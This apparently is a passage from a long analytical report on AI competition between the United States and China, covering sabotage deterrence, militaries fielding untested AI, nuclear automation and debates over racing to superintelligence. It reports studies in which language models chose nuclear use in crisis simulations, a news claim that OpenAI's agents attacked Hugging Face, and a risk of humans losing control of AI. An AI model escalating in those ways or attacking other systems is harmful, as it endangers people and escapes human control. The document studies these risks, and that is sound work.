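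*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for this kind of sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states are willing to try sabotage, but they are weak evidence that it would keep the peace between the United States and China. North Korea built a nuclear arsenal anyway, and neither Iran nor Nazi Germany had one to retaliate with.

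#### Detecting a dangerous project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and is able to sabotage it. AI development is harder to monitor than nuclear missiles, which need silos, submarines or launchers, because the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a far more powerful model the next.

Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a bid for dominance, and the service flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 27 percent of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a state that attacked every flagged project would mostly be attacking harmless ones.

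Hendrycks and colleagues foresee this difficulty. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would check a rival's code and report only whether the project was allowed. They call such inspections speculative. If inspections worked, they would make the standoff much safer but also allow the kind of verified agreement that MAIM is supposed to replace.

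#### Deciding where the red line is

A state making a deterrent threat has to specify what its rival must not do. This is harder for AI research than for nuclear testing, because a nuclear test is a clear event, while AI takes over research gradually. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, so a ban on "AI that does AI research" would need an agreed limit on how much of the research AI may do.

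Mueller warns that an exact red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

Fast progress makes a late red line especially risky. If AI made research ten times faster and a rival needed three months to notice, confirm and respond, the project would by then have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. An early red line avoids this, but it requires a government to attack a project that still looks harmless. In a 2025 reply, *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, describes the changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

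#### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation so terrible that neither side starts a war. Covert sabotage, by contrast, is attractive because it is cheap and deniable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker hide sabotage. But an attack that looks like a software bug doesn't warn the victim, who may repair the damage and carry on.

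A state that is behind may also be hard to deter from sabotage with a threat to retaliate in kind, because it gains if both projects are destroyed. A later chapter by Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen, citing a 2025 reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than sabotage, and each side would have a reason to escalate.

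Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the lower steps of the ladder might disappear. If AI companies became very good at stopping hackers and spies, a state could no longer carry out its threat quietly, and deterrence would depend on missiles alone. They call that situation dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, which is desirable for many other reasons, could therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

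There is a similar conflict over where to build data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Mueller notes that a state can make its threat to retaliate more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Building data centres far from cities therefore also makes them more tempting to attack.

These objections show that sabotage might not make anyone safer, but they don't rule out that states would try it. A government could find it worthwhile to delay a rival's project by a year, even if the delay solved nothing and the rival blamed that government for the attack.

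### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

Rendall and colleagues doubt that preventive war is likely, partly because policymakers don't believe in superintelligence. But this disbelief is unreliable protection, because the researchers think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and by then leaders would have little time to think. Disbelief could also keep governments from preparing for a loss of control.

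The danger of attacking a nuclear power is a more durable reason for restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with the other to stop activity that looks harmless. On this point they cite Burdette and Demelash, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But they also note that in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over a threatened change in the balance of power.

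An attack might not achieve much either. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is too large and spread out for a few small strikes to cripple it, and Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would work. In the ten-year example, each year of delay keeps the state's chance at 70 percent instead of 20 percent, a gain of 0.5. If the state would lose 10 in a war, as much as the whole prize, a 5 percent risk of escalation is enough to cancel the gain from one year of delay.

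China may not want to stop American progress, in which case spying would serve it better than sabotage. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster than the United States does. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

For now, a deliberate war between the United States and China over AI alone looks unlikely, because both countries would lose far more than they could reasonably expect to gain. Limited sabotage is easier to imagine because the attacker gives up little at first, the sabotage may stay secret, and leaders may underestimate the chance that the other side will retaliate on a larger scale.

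Taiwan is where fear of a rival's AI lead could most easily combine with an existing quarrel. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Fearon showed in 1995 that compromise is especially hard when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. If governments come to believe that advanced chips will decide which country leads in AI, neither side in a Taiwan crisis could easily give up access to them. A war over Taiwan's status could also spread to AI projects elsewhere. Mueller expects that either side might attack the other's data centres to weaken its economy or armed forces.

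## How armed forces might field AI before it is reliable

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can rush its own AI into military service instead of attacking. An unreliable system could then start or widen a war that neither government chose.

### Why armed forces might skip tests

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denies that an AI arms race exists but thinks that believing in one could do harm. Officers who expect a rival to field a new system first may accept a higher risk of accidents and cut short the tests that would reveal faults in their own. If the rival reasons the same way, both sides end up with accident-prone systems.

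Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 of the 30. The programme manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case shows that armed forces in a hurry cut tests, but because the pressure came from a budget rather than an enemy, it is only indirect evidence that fear of a rival would have the same effect.

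Scharre argues that armed forces, despite their reputation for adopting technology slowly, can rush one stage of a programme that is slow overall. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces also tolerate accidents more than most employers do. Accidents killed over 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

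Thorough testing of AI takes a long time, which makes it tempting to cut short. If a system passes 100 independent trials, its developers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than 3 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the results would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones. In 2019, an independent assessment by RAND found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

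### What the Pentagon has ordered

In a memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth judged delay to be riskier than imperfect alignment, which is the clearest official acceptance of haste. The department issued two other memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a note for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to speed up fielding, with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The board could therefore waive tests that only the department's own policy requires, but not tests that Congress requires. Hegseth also told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. This could weaken the framework for testing AI systems that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered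 in 2021.

Hegseth also tied funding to adoption. Whether an AI system keeps its funding will depend mainly on how much people use it and how much it helps missions, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. An officer who holds a system back for more testing would lower its usage figures. Hegseth wants developers to learn from use, with feedback from operators "within days not years". That can work well for office software, because staff notice its mistakes and report them, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only in a crisis nobody has yet experienced.

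The memorandum also changes who decides what a model is fit for. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had policies against military uses of their models, as Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues noted in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Hegseth told the department to use models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts by early July 2026. The department's dispute with Anthropic that year was over such restrictions. A supplier might restrict a use on moral grounds or because it thinks its model is too unreliable for the task. Under an "any lawful use" contract, it could still warn the department about reliability but could not forbid a lawful use.

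All of this is evidence of what the department intends, but it does not show that an untested system has caused an accident or that officers have stopped insisting on tests. Still, the systems are spreading quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

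Evidence about China is thinner. Scharre cites Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College on a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions. That idea is about speed and is little evidence of how thoroughly China tests its weapons. An American commission on AI and national security predicted that Russia and China would probably test their military AI less rigorously than the United States would. This prediction can encourage haste whether or not it is true, because officials who believe it may think testing puts only their own side at a disadvantage.

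### Whether military standards are falling

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that people are using claims of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI. They point out that the United States developed its methods for limiting technological risk during its nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped build the Hiroshima bomb, proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accept in everyday life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much is acceptable.

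According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and AI safety organisations now do both jobs and use established safety terms loosely. One example is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. This can uncover faults, but it does not show that a system fails less often than some agreed limit. The AI Now Institute, where both researchers work, calls it a weak substitute for testing whether a system is fit for a particular military purpose.

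Hegseth's memorandum supports part of this charge. He treated testing rules as obstacles and gave "the AI arms race" as a reason the forces must be able to replace components at commercial speed. But Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame technologists, whereas this order came from the head of the armed forces' own department. Their paper is also an argument about standards, and only records of failures could show that weaker standards have already made weapons less safe.

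Commanders have reason to reject weapons they cannot trust because, as Scharre acknowledges, armed forces want dependable systems and firm control over their own troops. Militaries often buy equipment that is tougher than the commercial version, even if it is heavier or harder to use.

This resistance should work well against frequent failures, since soldiers will soon complain about a targeting system that breaks down every week. It should work less well against rare failures because few people see one. A system that misreads one signal in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of handling 1,000 signals without an error, so an officer could use it for years and reasonably come to trust it. Scharre expects the pressure to cut corners to be greatest in wartime, when a commander may also have nothing better to use.

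### How faster fighting reduces control

Speed is one of the clearest advantages that machines have over people. Ships already defend themselves automatically against incoming missiles because a human crew would react too slowly. Scharre worries that rivalry could lead armed forces to automate much larger parts of a war. In 2016, Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. If both sides respond by automating more, they have less control over their forces without either gaining an advantage in speed.

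Financial markets have already had accidents of this type. Trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge or jump. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. Nobody can impose a similar halt on two countries at war, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

Faster fighting could also make wars harder to end. For a ceasefire to hold, each government must be able to stop its own forces and convince the enemy that it has done so. Suppose two governments agree to stop at noon, but an automated unit that has lost contact with its headquarters attacks at 12:05. The other side cannot easily tell whether the attack was a technical failure or a broken promise, and its own automated systems may respond before anyone can find out.

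### How a false alarm could become a battle

A hypothetical example shows how these problems could combine. Two navies face each other in a crisis, and one relies on an air-defence system trained on years of peacetime radar data.

The rival launches a new type of surveillance drone, unlike anything in those data. The system can only sort signals into the categories it was trained on, so it classifies the drone as the closest match, an incoming missile. The system then switches on the ship's targeting radar and fires interceptors. The rival's automated system detects both, correctly classifies the ship as firing, and fires back. The ship's crew now sees real missiles approaching, which seem to confirm the first alarm.

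If each automated response takes 20 seconds and commanders need five minutes to learn that the first signal was a drone, the two systems can respond to each other 15 times in between. By then people have died, so proof that the first alarm was false may not stop the fighting. Only one of the two systems made a mistake, so a country could test its own system perfectly and still be drawn into such a battle.

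Most errors would not lead to an uncontrolled exchange, because the chain of events can break at several points. Suppose the two sides' systems meet 1,000 unfamiliar signals a year and misread 1 percent of them. The other side's system responds to a tenth of these errors, and commanders fail to stop one response in 20. On average, that leads to one uncontrolled exchange every 20 years. In a crisis, however, the signals would be less familiar, the systems might be set to respond more readily, and commanders would have less time. If the chance of failure at each of the three steps doubled, the rate would be eight times as high, or one exchange every two and a half years.

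Requiring a person to approve the first shot would help if that person had time to think and another source of information. An operator who sees only the word "missile" on a screen can do little more than accept that label. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who get used to an AI system's advice may act on it with very little thought, which in effect leaves the decision to the system.

### Automating nuclear warning and launch

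The pressure to automate is especially strong with nuclear weapons because a missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour. Leaders have only part of that time to decide whether a warning is real, and software could analyse the data faster than their staff. A government may also want automation because it fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental research by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automating nuclear threats may make them more credible because humans have less control over them.

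The Soviet Union feared losing its leaders in a first strike, so in the 1980s it built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation better known as the "dead hand". According to accounts from after the Cold War, leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

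Such a system could make a crisis safer in one respect, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The dead hand was also designed to respond to nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. An AI system that judged whether an attack was on its way would have to interpret much more ambiguous data, so the Soviet precedent is little evidence of whether anyone could automate that judgement safely.

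Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

These commitments cover the decision, but AI could still shape the warnings and options that leaders receive beforehand. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's assessment would formally be in control, even without time to question it. The commitments are also hard to verify, since a foreign inspector who saw a person at the controls would not know how much that person relied on the software.

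### Language models in crisis games

Several research teams have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In each simulation in Rivera's experiment, one model played all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 types of action that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, 150 simulations in all.

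In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of all actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, which for GPT-3.5 meant about one per simulation. They made up about 7 percent of actions by GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training. All five models tended to build up their countries' armed forces, although they could have disarmed. These models are now far out of date, and Rivera and colleagues describe their work as an illustrative proof of concept.

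Payne's study used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, which averaged about 16 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (meant for the battlefield rather than destroying cities) in 95 percent of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
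|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases, and in only one of them did a model deliberately choose all-out war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. The opponent could not see that this was an accident.

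The 95 percent figure is less extreme than it looks because each game gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. With two players and 16 turns, a chance of about 9 percent at each decision would produce it, if the decisions were independent. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that escalated further each turn. No model ever made a concession, but under these rules conceding usually made a side more likely to lose. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few to support all of the findings with confidence.

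Jensen and colleagues instead asked eight models to choose between fixed options in 76 nuclear escalation scenarios, varying the wording and the country involved. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Most of these answers were threats, and the model that chose to use the weapons most often did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

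Small changes to a prompt can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40 percent of games in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, it launched in 93 percent. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons.

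A language model's play in a game is weak evidence of what a deployed system would do. The results depend on the rules, the wording and the instruction to win, and these studies include no comparison with people playing the same games. Armed forces are also more likely to use a language model to summarise intelligence or draft options than to let it make a head of state's decisions.

The inconsistency matters more for real use than the launch rates, because an adviser whose answers change from one occasion to the next is hard to rely on in any role. Part of the inconsistency in Jensen's study came from a setting that makes a model's answers more random, and an armed force could turn that setting down. But that would not fix the sensitivity to wording that Touchent found, and no test programme can try every way a frightened officer might phrase a question.

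## The objections that a lead buys safety and that there is no race

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still think a careful country should race. They argue a lead would give it time to work on safety and would keep a worse government from winning. Other critics doubt that the United States and China are racing at all, and some worry that talk of a race could start one.

### The case for getting ahead

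Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost over 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

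He fears above all that China's government will get there first. Coups and revolts have threatened every past dictator, but a dictator with an army and police force of obedient robots might stay in power for good.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead matters for safety. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can still trust their systems. A country that is two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after that pause, but a country that is two months ahead would fall four months behind, so he expects it to rush. Armstrong's model gives this argument some support, because its leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

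Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful because a government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by breaking the treaty and finishing first. He prefers how the United States handled nuclear weapons, using its strong position to offer other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building bombs. But the American lead, though it helped restrain smaller countries, did not stop the main rival, the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

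Others have made similar arguments. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he hoped could lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

### How much time a lead can buy

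By September 2026, Amodei thought companies had to not only invest in safety but also improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that he became convinced of this over the previous few months. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

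He still wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. But he now wants to use part of that lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner said a leader could. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

A leader that slows down gains only as much time for safety research as it was ahead, however it spreads the slowdown. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and slows to half of China's speed. China draws level after 24 months, during which the United States makes 12 months' worth of progress, so safety researchers have gained 12 months. If the United States stops completely, China draws level after 12 months, and the gain is again 12 months.

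Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On this calculation, gaining that much time would require a lead of a year or two, or a way to slow China too. If chip restrictions slowed China's progress by a fifth, the half-speed policy would gain 20 months instead of 12. The lead would also give more time if Chinese developers depended on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too.

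### Three conditions for a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the lead lasts, the leader uses it for safety, and the rival does not attack before the leader finishes.

Aschenbrenner himself doubts that the lead will last on the present course. He thinks China could outbuild the United States, because in the decade before he wrote, China added about as much electricity capacity as the whole American grid has. He also thought it was trivially easy for China to steal the key algorithms or a finished model from American companies, so he wants the companies to tighten security very soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less hopeful that the companies can do this. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most capable states, and they don't expect the problem to be fixed quickly.

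Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how long a lead has to be for one country to dominate another. If AI improves in small steps, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The usual answer is that AI might speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. They reply that humans are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid progress, in which case no country would hold the lead.

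The second condition is hard to meet because the lead over China does not belong to any one company. Suppose the leading American firm is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it spends three months on extra safety work, it will still be nine months ahead of China, but it will be two months behind that rival. To address this, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. He concedes that some forms of coordination would face legal obstacles and need government support.

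Racing to build a lead also leaves safety researchers less time. If a race doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many safety methods, such as tests for dangerous abilities, work by giving warnings, which are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. Laws and institutions also need time, and better AI can speed them up only to a limited extent.

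A defender of racing could answer that time is more useful near the end, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Losing a year early on might then be worthwhile if it gains six months later. This disagreement is hard to settle in advance because it depends on how much researchers can learn about much stronger models by studying today's.

The third condition conflicts with the first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the lead disappears if spies can steal the leader's work, but that if they cannot, the rival has a stronger reason to attack. They see three ways out. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely when a project needs so much power, construction and staff. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time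 to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman don't claim that racing is always irrational. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence, which the United States considers equally disastrous. A government that cares mainly about national survival would then go ahead. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If going ahead also carried more than an 11 percent chance of starting an equally disastrous war, the total risk would pass 20 percent and holding back would be better.

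### Whether the better side would stay better

The argument that a lead keeps a worse actor from winning also assumes that the winner stays democratic. Katzke and Futerman object that an AI able to overpower every foreign army could overpower American institutions too. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or part of the security services, would find a coup far easier. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

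In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead poorly supported, because Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in AI models would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

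These objections weaken the hope that a democratic victory would protect democracy, but it may still matter who wins. A democracy at least starts with courts, elections and a free press that might restrain whoever controls the AI. The case for racing depends on these institutions surviving the race, and Aschenbrenner offers little more than hope that they will.

### When holding back is the better choice

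The table below combines the payoff tables that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use in their reply. Each number is one country's payoff. They ask readers to focus more on how the numbers rank than on their size.

| What happens | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting that a lead brings dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
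| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns of numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last column, racing makes no difference to the country's result if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. On these numbers alone, racing is therefore the better choice whenever there is any chance that the rival will race.

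The case for restraint also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. With the numbers in the last column, holding back is better if it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would have a substantial effect, especially when combined with cooperation or deterrence, but they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. Aschenbrenner disagrees with them about the effect of restraint and advises the United States to assume that China will make an all-out effort.

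Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think a race would be far worse for everyone. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a country that sees more than an 11 percent chance of its rival doing the same, so even weak inspections might provide enough trust. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50 percent confident. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough.

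Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung contributed to the paper, so it is not wholly independent support for his position.

### Could faster progress calm relations?

Sarah Kreps argues for speed on grounds that don't depend on anyone winning the race. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the ambiguous period before it, which she considers the most dangerous. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might also help governments avoid crises, for example by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade.

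Her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, from signs such as published test results and the size of data centres. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to encourage secrecy, because each side wants to stop the other from copying its ideas. If so, moving as fast as Kreps recommends would reduce the openness her argument requires.

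A shorter period of uncertainty is also safer only if hurrying doesn't raise the yearly risk of war too much. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period to shorten. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, hurrying can't shorten the period by much.

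### Scharre's case against calling it an arms race

People who deny that there is a race may mean either that there is no military arms race or that no country is racing to AGI. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* makes the first argument. It uses Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Spending normally grew 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25 percent.

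Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. For AI spending alone to raise the whole budget by 10 percent in a year, it would have had to reach about $75 billion. Scharre notes that private companies spend far more on AI, but mostly on things that are not weapons. He compares AI to electricity, which armies use but which is not a weapon.

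His conclusion fits the most recent totals, since neither American nor Chinese military spending grew by 10 percent in 2025. But the $5 billion figure supports his argument less than it seems to, because Wallace's test is about how fast spending grows, which a figure for one year cannot show. A small category could double every year for several years and barely change the total. The estimate is also six years old, and no reliable figure for military AI spending has replaced it.

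Scharre's argument about the term "arms race" is stronger than his argument about money. He still calls the military competition a security dilemma, and he accepts that it resembles an arms race in the biological sense, where predators and prey keep getting faster without either gaining an advantage. Rejecting the label therefore does little to reduce armament risk.

### Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

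Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that people associated with the United States had largely created the story of a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no evidence in China's public statements, investment or concentration of resources that it was pursuing such a race. They add that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers were still moving between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to download.

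Some Americans benefit from the claim that the US is in a race with China. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on using copyrighted material would damage the country's chances against China. But people can also profit from a true claim, so a better test of whether there is a race is what the two governments do.

#### The United States

In 2026, American leaders talked as if they were in a race. President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

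American policy has been less consistent. A country racing to AGI would try to slow its competitors, and the controls on chip exports to China fit that pattern. But the government has since loosened them. In December 2025, for example, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that these looser controls, along with commercial deals, depart from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

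The evidence on secrecy is also mixed. The AI Action Plan is framed around winning, but it encourages American companies to release models that anyone can download, including their rivals. A government that believed the next model might decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to do that. This evidence suggests that the US government wants American companies to dominate the AI market and has not organised itself around reaching AGI first. The companies themselves may still be racing to AGI.

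#### China

Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing, but on other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's policy priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. Scharre's examples suggest that a country could do well this way, since he expects the larger long-term advantages of AI to come from using it throughout the economy.

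The gap between the countries' best models is weak evidence of China's intentions. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers China far behind the two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. A country could fall behind because it is not racing or because it is racing without enough chips. Looser export controls could help show which explanation fits China. If Chinese developers used most of their new chips to train the largest possible models, that would suggest a shortage had been holding them back. Beijing's priorities would be the better explanation if developers used the chips mainly to serve customers.

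China's AI Safety Governance Framework shows that Chinese authorities have considered loss of control. The first version, published in September 2024, listed the risk that AI might one day try to seize control from humans, and the framework has since reached version 3.0. Awareness of the danger isn't evidence of restraint, though, because American companies also publish safety frameworks while competing as hard as they can.

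Amodei's call for a slowdown also failed to win trust in China. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion was predictable, since Amodei had combined his proposal with support for chip restrictions. The reaction is evidence that China might reject limits written in America, but not that China is racing to superintelligence.

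On balance, the evidence points to a fierce commercial and technological rivalry more than a race between two governments to reach AGI. This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's argument. He predicted that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders saw how powerful AI was becoming, much as Google caught up after ChatGPT surprised it. He never claimed that the effort had already begun. Chinese policy could change faster than outsiders would notice.

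### How a false belief could start a race

A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing can cause the rival to race. Suppose we change Katzke and Futerman's payoffs so that racing alone is worth 9. Each government then holds back only if it is more than 50 percent confident that the other will. At first both are 70 percent confident, and neither is racing. Then a faulty intelligence report lowers Washington's confidence to 40 percent, and Washington starts to race. Beijing sees this, loses confidence too, and does the same. The report now looks correct, so officials in Washington may never learn that they started the race.

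Public argument could have the same effect as the faulty report. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that governments failed to deal with threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they treated these threats as matters of national defence. An American programme to win a race would give Chinese officials a good reason to start their own, even if they had previously dismissed the idea of superintelligence.

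Wrongly trusting a rival is also a mistake, and the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. In the example, a false belief in a race leaves each country with 1 instead of 10, while a country that trusts a rival determined to race gets 0 instead of 1. Supporters of racing would dispute those numbers. If living under a rival's superintelligence is much worse than taking part in an unsafe race, misplaced trust could do more harm than a false belief in a race.

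## The evidence that competition leaves safety work behind

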